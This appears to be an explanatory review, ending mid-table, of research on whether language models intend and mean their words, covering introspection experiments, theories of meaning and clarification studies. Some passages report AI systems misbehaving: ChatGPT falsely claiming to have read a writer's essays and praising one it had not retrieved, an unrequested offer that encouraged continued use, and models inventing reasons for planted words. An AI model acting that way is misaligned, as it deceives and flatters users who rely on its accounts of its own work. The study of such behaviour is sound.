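H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pᵥ log pᵥ)

The p's are the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary. If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, H is about 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, H is about 0.06. Low entropy means the network assigns nearly all the probability to one next token.

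The researchers had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts and had every model read all the answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Because this held for every model, the effect can't come from one model writing more predictable text than the rest. The effect remained when the researchers told all the models to talk like a pirate or a scientist.

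Post-training seems to produce the effect. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had about the same entropy on text from its post-trained version as on text from other models. Models of about two billion parameters showed almost no effect, and the largest ones tested showed the most. After training on example answers, OLMo-3 32B showed the effect on its own text only in the Assistant's turn. After further training on preferences between answers, it also showed it in the user's turn and in plain text.

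The researchers think that surprise explains part of this. They added one token to a text and measured the change in entropy, which followed a roughly straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H and H′ are the entropy before and after the new token, and S is the token's surprisal, which is high for an unlikely token. The constants a and β come from fitting the line. When a model samples from its own probabilities, S equals H on average, so the first term is zero for a typical token. For the base model, β was close to zero, so an ordinary token left its uncertainty about the same. For the post-trained model in a conversation, β was strongly negative, so even ordinary tokens reduced its uncertainty. Raising or lowering the network's internal representation of surprise also changed its entropy, so the representation helps cause the effect.

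Post-trained models also settle on a subject early. When asked 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the post-trained model mostly named the same few foods, while the base model gave more varied answers. When the researchers began the answer with a food the model would not normally pick, such as "Haggis is", its entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the user had asked about haggis.

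Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulating a character towards acting as one. The entropy was lowest when a model both wrote and read as its default Assistant, so that character does seem to have a special status in the network. But lower entropy doesn't require a thought like "I wrote this". A network's own text contains words it assigns high probability, and under the researchers' formula, a run of such words would make it more certain. People also find their own writing easy to follow, even if they don't remember writing it.

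### Asking a model whether it meant a word

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested what models say about a prefill, which is text that someone else puts in a model's turn. The model read a sentence and had to answer with the word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or it was an accident. The model usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident.

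A model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and inferring that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or by drawing on its own earlier activity, which might still hold traces of what it had been about to say. To test this, Lindsey recorded the network's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after the same request about other words. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern for "bread" to the network's activity while it read the sentence, before the prefilled answer. After this change, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, although the text of the conversation was the same.

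Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with controls for simpler explanations:

- Adding the pattern for a different random word served as a comparison, in case any disturbance would make the model accept a word.
- Adding the right pattern later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect.
- Asking the model to copy out the original sentence checked that the change had not simply overwritten what it read.

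The effect was strongest in a layer just over halfway through the network. In Lindsey's other experiments, the best place to add a pattern was about two-thirds of the way through, but adding it there didn't work in this one. The verdict about "bread" therefore probably depends on a separate mechanism rather than a general ability to inspect the network's own states.

When the model accepted a planted word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example it gave a plausible reason and stuck to it. In another it began to explain "bread" but abandoned the explanation as bizarre. Neither explanation mentioned the real cause, which was the planted pattern.

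This is the most direct evidence that a model's claim to have meant something can depend on earlier activity in the network. But Lindsey suggests a modest mechanism, a check of how well the word matches what the network had been predicting. "I meant to say it" would then mean "I was likely to say it". The task makes it hard to separate meaning to say a word from being likely to say it, because the model has to give whatever word comes to mind, and a model with "bread" strongly active is also about to say "bread". In a real conversation, a speaker can have a word in mind and decide not to use it.

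Lindsey found that models can sometimes represent a concept without writing about it. When told to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 represented aquariums in its middle layers, but the representation had faded by the last layer and did not affect the copied sentence. A stronger test of intention would be to plant a word that the model had a reason not to say, then check whether the model still claimed to have meant that word.

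Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and depend on context. In a related experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named a planted concept in only about 20% of trials, even under the best conditions. Each experiment used only one or a few prompts, and nothing like this planting happens in a model's training or ordinary use. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best of the models tested, but today's models are far more capable.

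### People who explain choices they didn't make

People, like models, can invent reasons. In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photo they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the switches and readily gave reasons. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

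The feeling of having meant something can also be wrong. Wegner and Wheatley (1999) had two people jointly move a cursor over pictures of small objects. One of them secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop, for example on a swan. The other rated the stop as more intentional if they heard the word "swan" through headphones a few seconds before it than if they heard it a second after. Lindsey's result is similar, since the model claimed the word as its own only when the concept was planted before it.

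Lind and colleagues (2014) did something similar with speech. People named colours aloud while hearing their own voice through headphones, and the researchers sometimes replaced it with a recording of the same person saying a different colour. When the timing was right, people missed about two-thirds of the replacements. In 85% of those cases, they took the inserted word for one they had said themselves. They seem to have worked out what they had said partly by listening, as Dennett's account of speech would predict.

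If a wrong explanation disqualified a speaker, it would disqualify people too. But psychologists had to deceive people to get these errors, and we can usually check what someone meant against what they do. A person who names the wrong colour while sorting paint will still put the tin on the right shelf. A model's statement about what it meant needs the same kind of support, from its later actions or its internal activity.

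### Verdicts that come afterwards

Asvin G. and Lindsey studied how a model makes such a judgment. They told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone had supplied the beginning of its answer. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. The researchers changed the stored results for the user's question but left the answer unchanged.

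In one version, the user asked the model to think of a food, and the model chose one freely. It correctly reported that nobody had supplied its opening words. The researchers then replaced the stored results for this question with those for a request to describe haggis, and the model reported that someone else had supplied its opening words. For each of the eight subjects tested, including sports and philosophers, at least one timing of the switch produced this false report.

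They could also make the model accept words that weren't its own. When they started its answer to the general question about food with "Haggis is", the model usually detected the insertion. After they swapped in the stored results for the haggis request, it no longer did. In the five subjects where short openings reliably triggered detection, the probability that the model reported a prefill fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

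The switch worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was finished, just before the verdict. The model must therefore have been comparing the answer with its stored record of the question at that moment, rather than simply reading off a label attached to the words when it produced them. The part of the switch that changed the verdict also lay outside the network's representations of surprise and entropy, so a model's reaction to its own text can disagree with its judgment of who wrote it.

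Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether past internal states remain available to a model. They planted a concept in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the scripted first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped planting it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text contained no clue, so any trace of the concept had to come from the stored results of the earlier processing.

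When the prompt was just the question, planting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model could have access to its earlier states, planting a concept raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Planting had almost no effect on questions with obvious answers, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, but it shifted the answers to some confusing questions by as much as 25.8 percentage points. Part of the effect may therefore be general uncertainty.

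With the most favourable prompt, the network's internal activity also showed which concept the researchers had planted almost every time for programming and 89% of the time for death, but never for cats or bread. Signs of detection were strong in the later layers and then weakened sharply just before the output. A model that answers "no" may therefore have information in its internal activity that its answer leaves out.

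But the result depended heavily on wording. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed salient worked better than describing the experiment accurately. With the vague question, a page of meaningless filler text helped more than the explanation did. In a larger Llama model, the explanation instead reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Critics dispute whether results like these amount to introspection. Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models which detect planted concepts can't reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a matching change to the text they read. The models may only be detecting that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that reading a concept out of the network shows that the concept's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit and don't claim that the model monitors its own thoughts.

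A model's later answers can draw on its earlier internal states, so if it did form an intention before it spoke, some record of that intention could survive and inform a later report. But these experiments planted single words or themes, such as "bread" or "death". An intention to tell someone that the bread is stale would have to include a claim about the bread and a person to tell, and none of the experiments planted or recovered anything like that.

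## Meaning without a speaker who means it

When Claude answers that Madrid is the capital of Spain, most users would call the answer true, and only a meaningful sentence can be true. But influential theories explain meaning by what speakers intend, and there are serious reasons to doubt that chatbots intend to tell anyone anything. Stone and Stojnić present the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

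- Chatbot text is meaningful.
- Text is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Three claims cannot all be true: chatbot text is meaningful, chatbots have no intentions, and meaningful text requires communicative intentions. Philosophers have rejected each of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the first. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the second. Stone and Stojnić reject the third, for text produced by people as well as by chatbots.

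### A bat in the window

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If that judgment is right, Sita's intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' reading was more natural and would have made her sentence true.

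According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, what a pronoun refers to also depends on the speaker's intention. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" probably means that Maya was wearing the glasses. If Sita can see that far only with her red glasses on, it probably means that Sita was. It could also mean that one woman was wearing the other's glasses. Words like "tall" depend on intention in a similar way. Suppose Malik is five and 130 centimetres tall, and the average for his age is under 110. "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that when a language model produces such a sentence, there is no intention to determine which reading is correct, so the sentence makes no definite claim.

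These examples show at most that some chatbot sentences are indefinite. The argument that all of them are meaningless goes roughly as follows:

1. Sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves, and the same string could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages.
2. A community's conventions give its words their meanings, and conventions differ. "There is something in the boot" could be about a car in Britain but would be about footwear in Canada.
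3. Something must therefore connect each use of a word to one set of conventions. In people, this is a combination of beliefs about what words mean and an intention to express something.
4. Language models have no such beliefs or intentions, so nothing connects their output to English in particular.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require speakers to think about conventions. Sita has an implicit intention to talk about the animal if her concept of that animal is what leads her to say "bat". They argue that models lack even this implicit intention. The software that cuts text into tokens often splits words into meaningless pieces. Networks of the same kind also process proteins and brain scans, and the numbers a network receives don't indicate which kind of data they represent. When Sita hesitates between two wordings, both express what she wants to say, whereas a model may sample from continuations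 with quite different content.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. This is true only of the numbers the network starts with. Attention then changes them according to the surrounding words, as it does for "racket". Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that models generally distinguish fine-grained word senses. If a representation of the animal sense led a network to produce the word "bat", the network would have much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as an implicit intention. They could reply that this state represents only how words go together and has nothing to do with animals. Their argument would then depend on whether text alone can connect a network with the world, which examples of ambiguity do not settle.

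### Why the text still seems to make sense

If chatbot text is meaningless, its usefulness needs explaining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail in the shape of a sentence. A reader would read the trail automatically, even knowing that an ant had made it. The reader would in effect be pretending that a competent English speaker had written it, and if pressed would agree that it meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what the reader reads into it ersatz meaning.

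In their view, we do the same with chatbots, and this often works. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The user assumes that "bat" refers to the animal because that reading makes the answer relevant and likely to teach them something. By treating the text as if it came from a rational, cooperative speaker, the user gains a true belief.

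Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a user who took this answer to be about sports equipment would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it. That is hard to believe. A patient who misreads the correct dose of a medicine in a chatbot's answer has made a mistake about what the text says, whereas if the chatbot gives the wrong dose, the mistake is in the text. On the ersatz view, the text says nothing in either case, so this difference has to be redescribed as one between more and less useful ways of pretending.

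Stone and Stojnić make a related complaint about sceptics who describe chatbot text as only *apparently* meaningful. ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that it had read every word of her essays, and the obvious criticism is that this was false. A sceptic has to say instead that ChatGPT produced text that readers tend to interpret as a false claim. This description is clumsy but could still be correct, so the case against the sceptics has to come from examples in which people, too, produce words they don't mean.

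### Crediting ChatGPT with intentions

Cappelen and Dever avoid the problem by starting from what anyone can observe. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. They then reason from there in steps:

- Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are a kind of action.
- Anything that acts has intentions.
- Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.

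Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT has knowledge because it reliably gives correct answers, and that it has beliefs because it has knowledge. They conclude that it is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, and call this the Whole Hog Thesis.

Cappelen and Dever treat these links as reasonable inferences, not as true by definition. When we see an action, we can reasonably infer an intention behind it, and we would need strong evidence to give up that inference. We learn about other people's minds this way, without examining their neurons or agreeing on a theory of mind. Cappelen and Dever therefore think that the details of how ChatGPT works don't matter to the question, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack intentions consists mostly of such details. Cappelen and Dever also don't think that odd mistakes are evidence against having a mind, since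 children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

Saying "ChatGPT answers the question" may already assume that ChatGPT has intentions. A skeptic would say only that a correct sentence appears after the question. A search engine can also display "Paris" in response to the same question, and few people would infer that it intends anything. Cappelen and Dever defend ordinary descriptions as the best available starting point, but they need a reason to take "ChatGPT answered me" more literally than "the search engine found it".

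Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never say what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, or where exactly Grice went wrong. The omission is deliberate, since Cappelen and Dever want their argument to work whatever intentions turn out to consist in. It isn't fatal in itself, because we attribute intentions to people without being able to say what they consist in. But it makes the argument little help when the evidence conflicts. Even if we grant that ChatGPT acted intentionally when it called Guinzburg's essay "stunning" without having retrieved it, it could have intended to inform her, to please her or to keep her talking. With a person, we could look at the rest of their life for clues. We can infer from the action only that ChatGPT had some intention, but what it meant, if anything, depends on which intention it had.

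### Words that nobody meant to say

Stone and Stojnić's own solution begins with accidents in human communication. Suppose Dr. X texts "Don't forget the test at 4pm", intending the message for their child, but sends it to a nurse, who carries out a test on a patient at four. The nurse can reasonably claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to reply that the nurse had suffered an illusion of meaning.

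The example shows that words can be meaningful to a reader the writer never had in mind, but not that they can be meaningful without any intention, because Dr. X did mean to tell someone something. Someone who thinks meaning requires intention could even say that "the test" referred to the child's test and that the nurse misread it.

In another of their examples, the speaker addresses the right person. Dr. X wants Mary, the patient in Room 9, to have her medication at six. The doctor's watch shows four, so the doctor points to the room and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, so it is really five. The nurse can truthfully report being told to give Jane her medication at seven, although the doctor did not intend this.

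In a slip of the tongue, the speaker doesn't even intend the words. Stone and Stojnić imagine someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The sentence is false and would be marked wrong in a quiz, which wouldn't be so if it were meaningless or if "rats" meant "cats" here. So a word can have its ordinary meaning even when the speaker didn't intend to use it.

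A defender of intentions can reply that the speaker at least intended to speak English. The slip is compatible with that, but a general intention to speak English can't explain why the word was "rats" or which "bat" Sita used. Stone and Stojnić explain both cases by saying that the word is whichever entry the speaker's word-finding process selected from the mental lexicon. Intention usually guides that selection. Sita selected the word for the animal, as she intended, but the quiz contestant selected "rats" despite intending something else.

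### Form, history and coherence

On Stone and Stojnić's theory, text is meaningful if it has conventional forms with the right causal history and fits into a coherent discourse. People and chatbots can both meet these conditions.

A word's history determines which word it is. "Racket" meaning sports equipment goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound, so they are different words that look alike. Someone uses one of them when their word-finding process selects an entry they learned from other speakers, who learned it from others, back to whoever coined it. A wave that scratches "Spain" into the sand involves no such selection, so it produces no word. A language model learns from text in which people used these words, forms different internal patterns for their different senses,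 and uses those patterns to produce output.

The conventions of a language give meaning to the words a system produces, even if the system doesn't follow those conventions intentionally. Stone and Stojnić compare this to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though the program has no intention of obeying the rules.

Pronouns are harder, because their reference changes with each use. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle this too. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did. It is Stanley if the sentence is comparing two things that happened to Stanley. They use a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler to show that listeners are applying a rule and not just guessing at the speaker's intention:

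"Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her."

People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If they were only looking for the most sensible thing the speaker could have intended, they would take "her" to mean Thatcher, the only woman mentioned and someone Bush could plausibly admire.

This is good evidence that rules limit what a pronoun can refer to, but the rules leave some choices open. The words about Phil, Stanley and Liz don't determine whether the speaker is reporting a reaction or making a comparison. If the speaker is a person, what was going on in their head could determine it, but for a chatbot the answer would have to come from a state of the network or from the rest of the conversation.

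The conversation usually settles what words like "tall" and "she" mean in a chatbot's reply. If a parent asks whether their son is tall for a five-year-old, a chatbot that replies "Malik is quite tall" is comparing him with five-year-olds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye exempt cases in which a model is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. But nearly everything a chatbot writes is a reply to a prompt, so their examples show far less of its text to be indefinite than their conclusion requires.

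Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, accepts that some output will stay indefinite. If a model is trained on many texts about both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis the shipping magnate, the name "Aristotle" in its output is ambiguous. A mention of the four causes or of Jackie Onassis will usually settle which man a sentence is about, but sometimes nothing will. People are also sometimes ambiguous without noticing. Green leaves it to human readers to decide whether a sentence like "The metal is not warm enough" is about keeping food warm or working iron.

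### Speaking Swahili without knowing what it means

Green defends the claim that chatbot text has meaning by dividing Austin's linguistic acts more finely. Before anyone can assert or ask something, they have to utter words *as* words of some language, which Austin called a phatic act. In Green's example, someone could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The words would still mean that the dog barks, and the person could say something true without knowing what it was. If dust settled on the floor in the same shape, it would contain no words, because grammar played no part in forming it.

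Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings, whether or not the models understand those words or assert anything with them. Green thinks the "stochastic parrots" paper overlooked this when it inferred a lack of meaning from a lack of communicative intent.

But sensitivity to grammar can't be enough. A program that made up strings for an invented language might produce "Mbwa anabweka" by chance, with a noun and a verb in the right places, and it would not be speaking Swahili. The words also have to come from Swahili, so Green's argument needs something like Stone and Stojnić's causal history. Language models meet this condition because they learned their words from people's texts.

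A thought experiment by Hattiangadi and Schoubye seems to count against relying on history. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same parameters and produce the same output. They conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier would also produce the same page from either community's books, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has the meaning of the original. A machine can therefore pass on meaning without being sensitive to it. A language model differs from a photocopier in that it puts words together in new ways. But people routinely give new sentences meaning by combining familiar words, so novelty alone is no reason to think the meaning is lost.

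### How a name reaches a machine

Names are the clearest test of how far a word's history can determine what it refers to, because the link between a name and its bearer is arbitrary. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's influential account, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back from us to the people who named him. Most speakers in the chain never met him, and some had false beliefs about him. But Kripke also held that each speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as whoever they learned it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, your use of it doesn't refer to the emperor.

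Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe several ways to explain meaning without a speaker's intention. Koch argues that a model's design replaces this intention, since developers build models to continue the usage in their training text. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a word's reference.

The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who have dealt with the person or thing named and can add information about it, from its consumers, who rely on what producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a text-only model would be a consumer of every name it uses. The sceptics would still be partly right, because such a model can refer to things only if someone else has encountered them. But Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, so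 applying his distinction to models means dropping that part of his theory.

In Ruth Millikan's theory of language, a word can have meaning on a particular occasion without anyone intending it. Words survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers, and a particular use gets its meaning from this history, provided the history helps explain why the word appeared on that occasion. That history doesn't explain the ant's trail, but it is a large part of why a language model writes "Aristotle" after a question about the four causes.

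A history of past use can't explain what a new name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure, and it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. They take this as a reason to credit the model with an intention to refer to him. Stone and Stojnić reply by imagining a friend who writes a similar text while thinking of the politician Paul Barras and misremembering the facts. They say that this text would also be about Robespierre, because it describes him. Their verdict here is less secure than the one about "rats", since one could also say that the friend wrote falsehoods about Barras. At most, the example shows that a detailed description can determine what a name refers to in place of an intention.

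### Borrowing a purpose from the designers

Alternatively, the intentions may belong to the people who built the system. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and get messages from the same bank. Each "Samuel" refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either when the message went out. The standing intentions of the bank, its programmers and its customers are enough to establish the reference. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" can likewise state a truth, because its makers designed it to. On this view, ChatGPT's sentences can be true because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences, and succeeded.

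The essay rejects Koch's view that a model inherits references from its training text. It argues that the text supplies only data about word sequences, just as someone could count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. But this comparison understates what a model learns from the text. To predict what follows "Aristotle", a network has to learn much of what people have written about Aristotle, and the essay itself says that a trained model has implicitly absorbed a semantics and a conception of the world. Some of the essay's evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which mostly repeats published descriptions.

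The designers' purpose explains why a false answer is a failure of the system, as a wrong reading is a failure of a thermostat. But it is too general to explain what particular words refer to, since no designer chose the references in a given reply. Those references have to come from how people have used the words and from the conversation. The essay agrees that human text is essential. If a duplicate of ChatGPT came into existence by accident, without training on human text, its output would be neither true nor false.

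### The same sentence with and without a speaker

The claim that every meaningful sentence must have a communicative intention behind it is the weakest of the three, because it already fails for people. What the words mean and what the speaker means usually coincide in ordinary speech, but they differ in cases such as slips of the tongue and stopped watches. Chatbot text may be a case in which the words regularly have a meaning although nobody means anything by them.

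Stone and Stojnić imagine three systems that could have produced Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT. One passes each message to a crowd of human workers who reply at impossible speed. Another finds relevant passages in a collection of texts and stitches them together with simple paraphrases. The third is an actual chatbot. Guinzburg would have read the same words in each case. On their theory, the sentences would also have had the same meaning, though only the workers would clearly have been telling her something.

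A meaningful or true answer is therefore no evidence that a chatbot intended to communicate. The columnist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days, and he enrolled them in one it suggested. The name it gave would still have referred to a real camp, and the information would still have been good enough to act on, even if nothing in GPT-5 had aimed to inform him.

Some grounds for criticising a text can't be found by looking at its meaning alone. ChatGPT offered to write a paragraph for Guinzburg's letter to the literary agent, although she had never asked for help with writing. The offer was clear and need not have contained anything false. Stone and Stojnić object to it because it encouraged her to keep using the tool.

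## Shared knowledge, commitment and correction

After hearing a sentence, a listener can object to it, ask the speaker to explain it, or later point out that it was false. Speakers expect this, and they fit what they say to what the listener already knows. Some psychologists and philosophers therefore look for the difference between speaking and producing text in the interaction between speaker and listener, which is easier to observe than the speaker's intentions.

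### How people build common ground

The common ground of a conversation is what the parties take each other to know and accept. In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people add to it, a process they called grounding. As Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the theory in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, one person puts forward an expression, and the other gives some evidence of having understood it, such as "got it", a suitable action or a question. They continue until they understand each other well enough for their purpose, which requires perfect accuracy for air traffic controllers but little more than politeness for people chatting in a checkout queue.

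*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) describes how people acknowledge what someone said ("I see"), ask for clarification, or repair a misunderstanding, for example by explaining that they wanted the program in JavaScript, not Python. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) includes an example of clarification between two people playing a video game together. One asked, "Can you put your other portal up here?", and the other asked where before doing anything.

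Zeng's team, which included Brennan, studied how common ground grows. A "director" saw a sequence of pictures of twelve baskets and described them by text message to a "matcher". The matcher had to find them among sixteen pictures and put them in the same order. Baskets don't have names, so the partners had to invent some. Each pair did this four times, with the same baskets in a new order each time. One pair tried several descriptions of a basket in the first two rounds and had settled on "scary rodent" by the third. Someone in another pair mentioned "the one we worked hard on last time", which would mean nothing to an outsider. Over the four rounds, the human pairs made fewer mistakes and used fewer words.

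The researchers also put GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, in one or both roles.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in the first round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | About 80% | Rose to over 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | Fell to 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | About 85% | Fell by about 15 points a round |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | No improvement |

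Pairs of models used about three times as many words as pairs of people in the first round, and they used no fewer words in the last round. A human matcher typed "ok", while GPT-5.2 in the same role repeated the whole description of the basket it had just placed. As director, it sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked. Some people who began by asking it questions gave up.

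Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no hint of an ability to build common ground. This is too strong, because they switched off its written reasoning to keep the conversation quick. In follow-up tests with reasoning on, pairs of models placed between 83% and 100% of the baskets correctly in every round, with no steady decline, though they still talked too much and there were only one or two runs at each setting. Part of the original decline came from the director describing the baskets in the wrong order, which is a failure to track the task rather than what the partner knows. The wordiness is better evidence of a failure to build common ground, since a director tracking what the matcher had learned would have no reason to start again each time.

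### More text, less in common

GPT-5.2 received the full text of the earlier messages, so it didn't lack information about what the partners had agreed. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, explains why more text may not bring a model's assumptions closer to its user's. Engineers use "context" for the text a model can take in at once, the amount of which has grown enormously. Philosophers of language, following Robert Stalnaker, use it for what the parties to a conversation jointly take for granted. If two people take different things for granted, they usually discover it and adjust. Gvoždiak thinks a person and a language model can never fully adjust in this way, because the assumptions available to each are too different.

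Suppose a tenant uploads a 300-page file of correspondence about a flat. The model can process every page, but the tenant may have read only two. The model then has far more text to work with, but the tenant is familiar with a smaller share of it, and nothing in the file indicates which two pages the tenant has read.

A chatbot also answers all kinds of people in all kinds of situations, without most of the cues that tell a doctor or a shop assistant who is asking and why. Users have to type this information in. Prompting guides advise them to give the model a role, such as teacher, and Gvoždiak points out that this also confines the user to a simple role, such as pupil. He calls the result "context frustration", in which people supply more and more context and still find that the model's answers miss the point.

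This describes a familiar experience well, but the claim that full adjustment is impossible needs more support. Two people with very different lives can establish that the budget is $4,000 and that the meeting is on Tuesday. They need a record of what they have accepted for the conversation, and each needs to rely on the other to use it. A language model can keep such a record in text. Researchers can measure whether it generates a clarifying question when the record has a gap.

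### Asking before answering

Shaikh and colleagues labelled the conversational moves in logs of people using OpenAI's models and, for comparison, in conversations where a person played the assistant. The models asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns, and users asked the models for clarification three times as often. Users also had to correct or rephrase their requests in about 23% of their turns, compared with about 7% when the assistant was a person. These problems tended to recur within a conversation. In one set of logs, 12% of conversations began with a correction or a similar move, and after such a start there was a 30% chance that the next turn would be another.

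But the human assistants also asked for clarification in only about 2% of their turns. The comparison is rough because they were mostly handling routine requests, but it suggests that asking too few questions was not the models' main fault. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long answer that covers every interpretation replaces a question, but leaves the user to find the relevant part.

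The same researchers collected about 1,700 real requests that seemed likely to lead to trouble, together with some that didn't. One was "I need to remove a heart", which could come from a surgeon, a cook or someone editing a photo. Models from 2024 and early 2025 nearly always responded suitably when no question was necessary, but they asked one in only about 2% of the cases that called for it. Some of those cases are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is on the list, though a general answer to it is useful. When a small model was told to ask questions wherever another model predicted trouble, its overall score rose to 54%, more than twice the average for the others. So the models' failure to ask seems to reflect their default behaviour more than a lack of ability.

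Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found the same gap more directly. Models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked to judge it, but when asked the question itself, they overwhelmingly answered without seeking clarification. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), however, found that people rarely ask directly about an ambiguous reference, while models sometimes do.

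A wrong guess does more harm when a model bases a long piece of work on it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computing tasks. Each task had a complete version and six versions with something vague or missing. It also varied the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context, and included 20,160 runs in total.

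- When the goal was missing, only 12.5% of runs succeeded. The researchers estimate that this would have risen to about 37% if someone had answered the questions the agents asked.
- When a restriction was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the unstated rule in nearly every run. Answering their questions would have helped very little, because they rarely asked about restrictions.

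It would be unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule it never received, and a new employee might do the same. The choice of harness affected how often agents asked for clarification more than the choice of model did. With one of the four harnesses, agents asked in about 27% of the incomplete tasks, compared with roughly 9% to 11% with the other three. If asking is a sign of concern for what the user wants, that concern depends partly on the surrounding software.

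In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions given to three agents that search the web and write reports with citations. For example, they cut "during the COVID-19 pandemic" from a question about home delivery of HIV medicines. The agents usually gave no indication that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and continued. The reports answered the original questions less well, but their citations were about as accurate, so a reader would usually get a well-sourced answer to a slightly different question without being warned.

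Asking also has a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three prepared answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who wanted a lock within a week that they could fit themselves might be offered one that was suitable for self-fitting but took two weeks to arrive.

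| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
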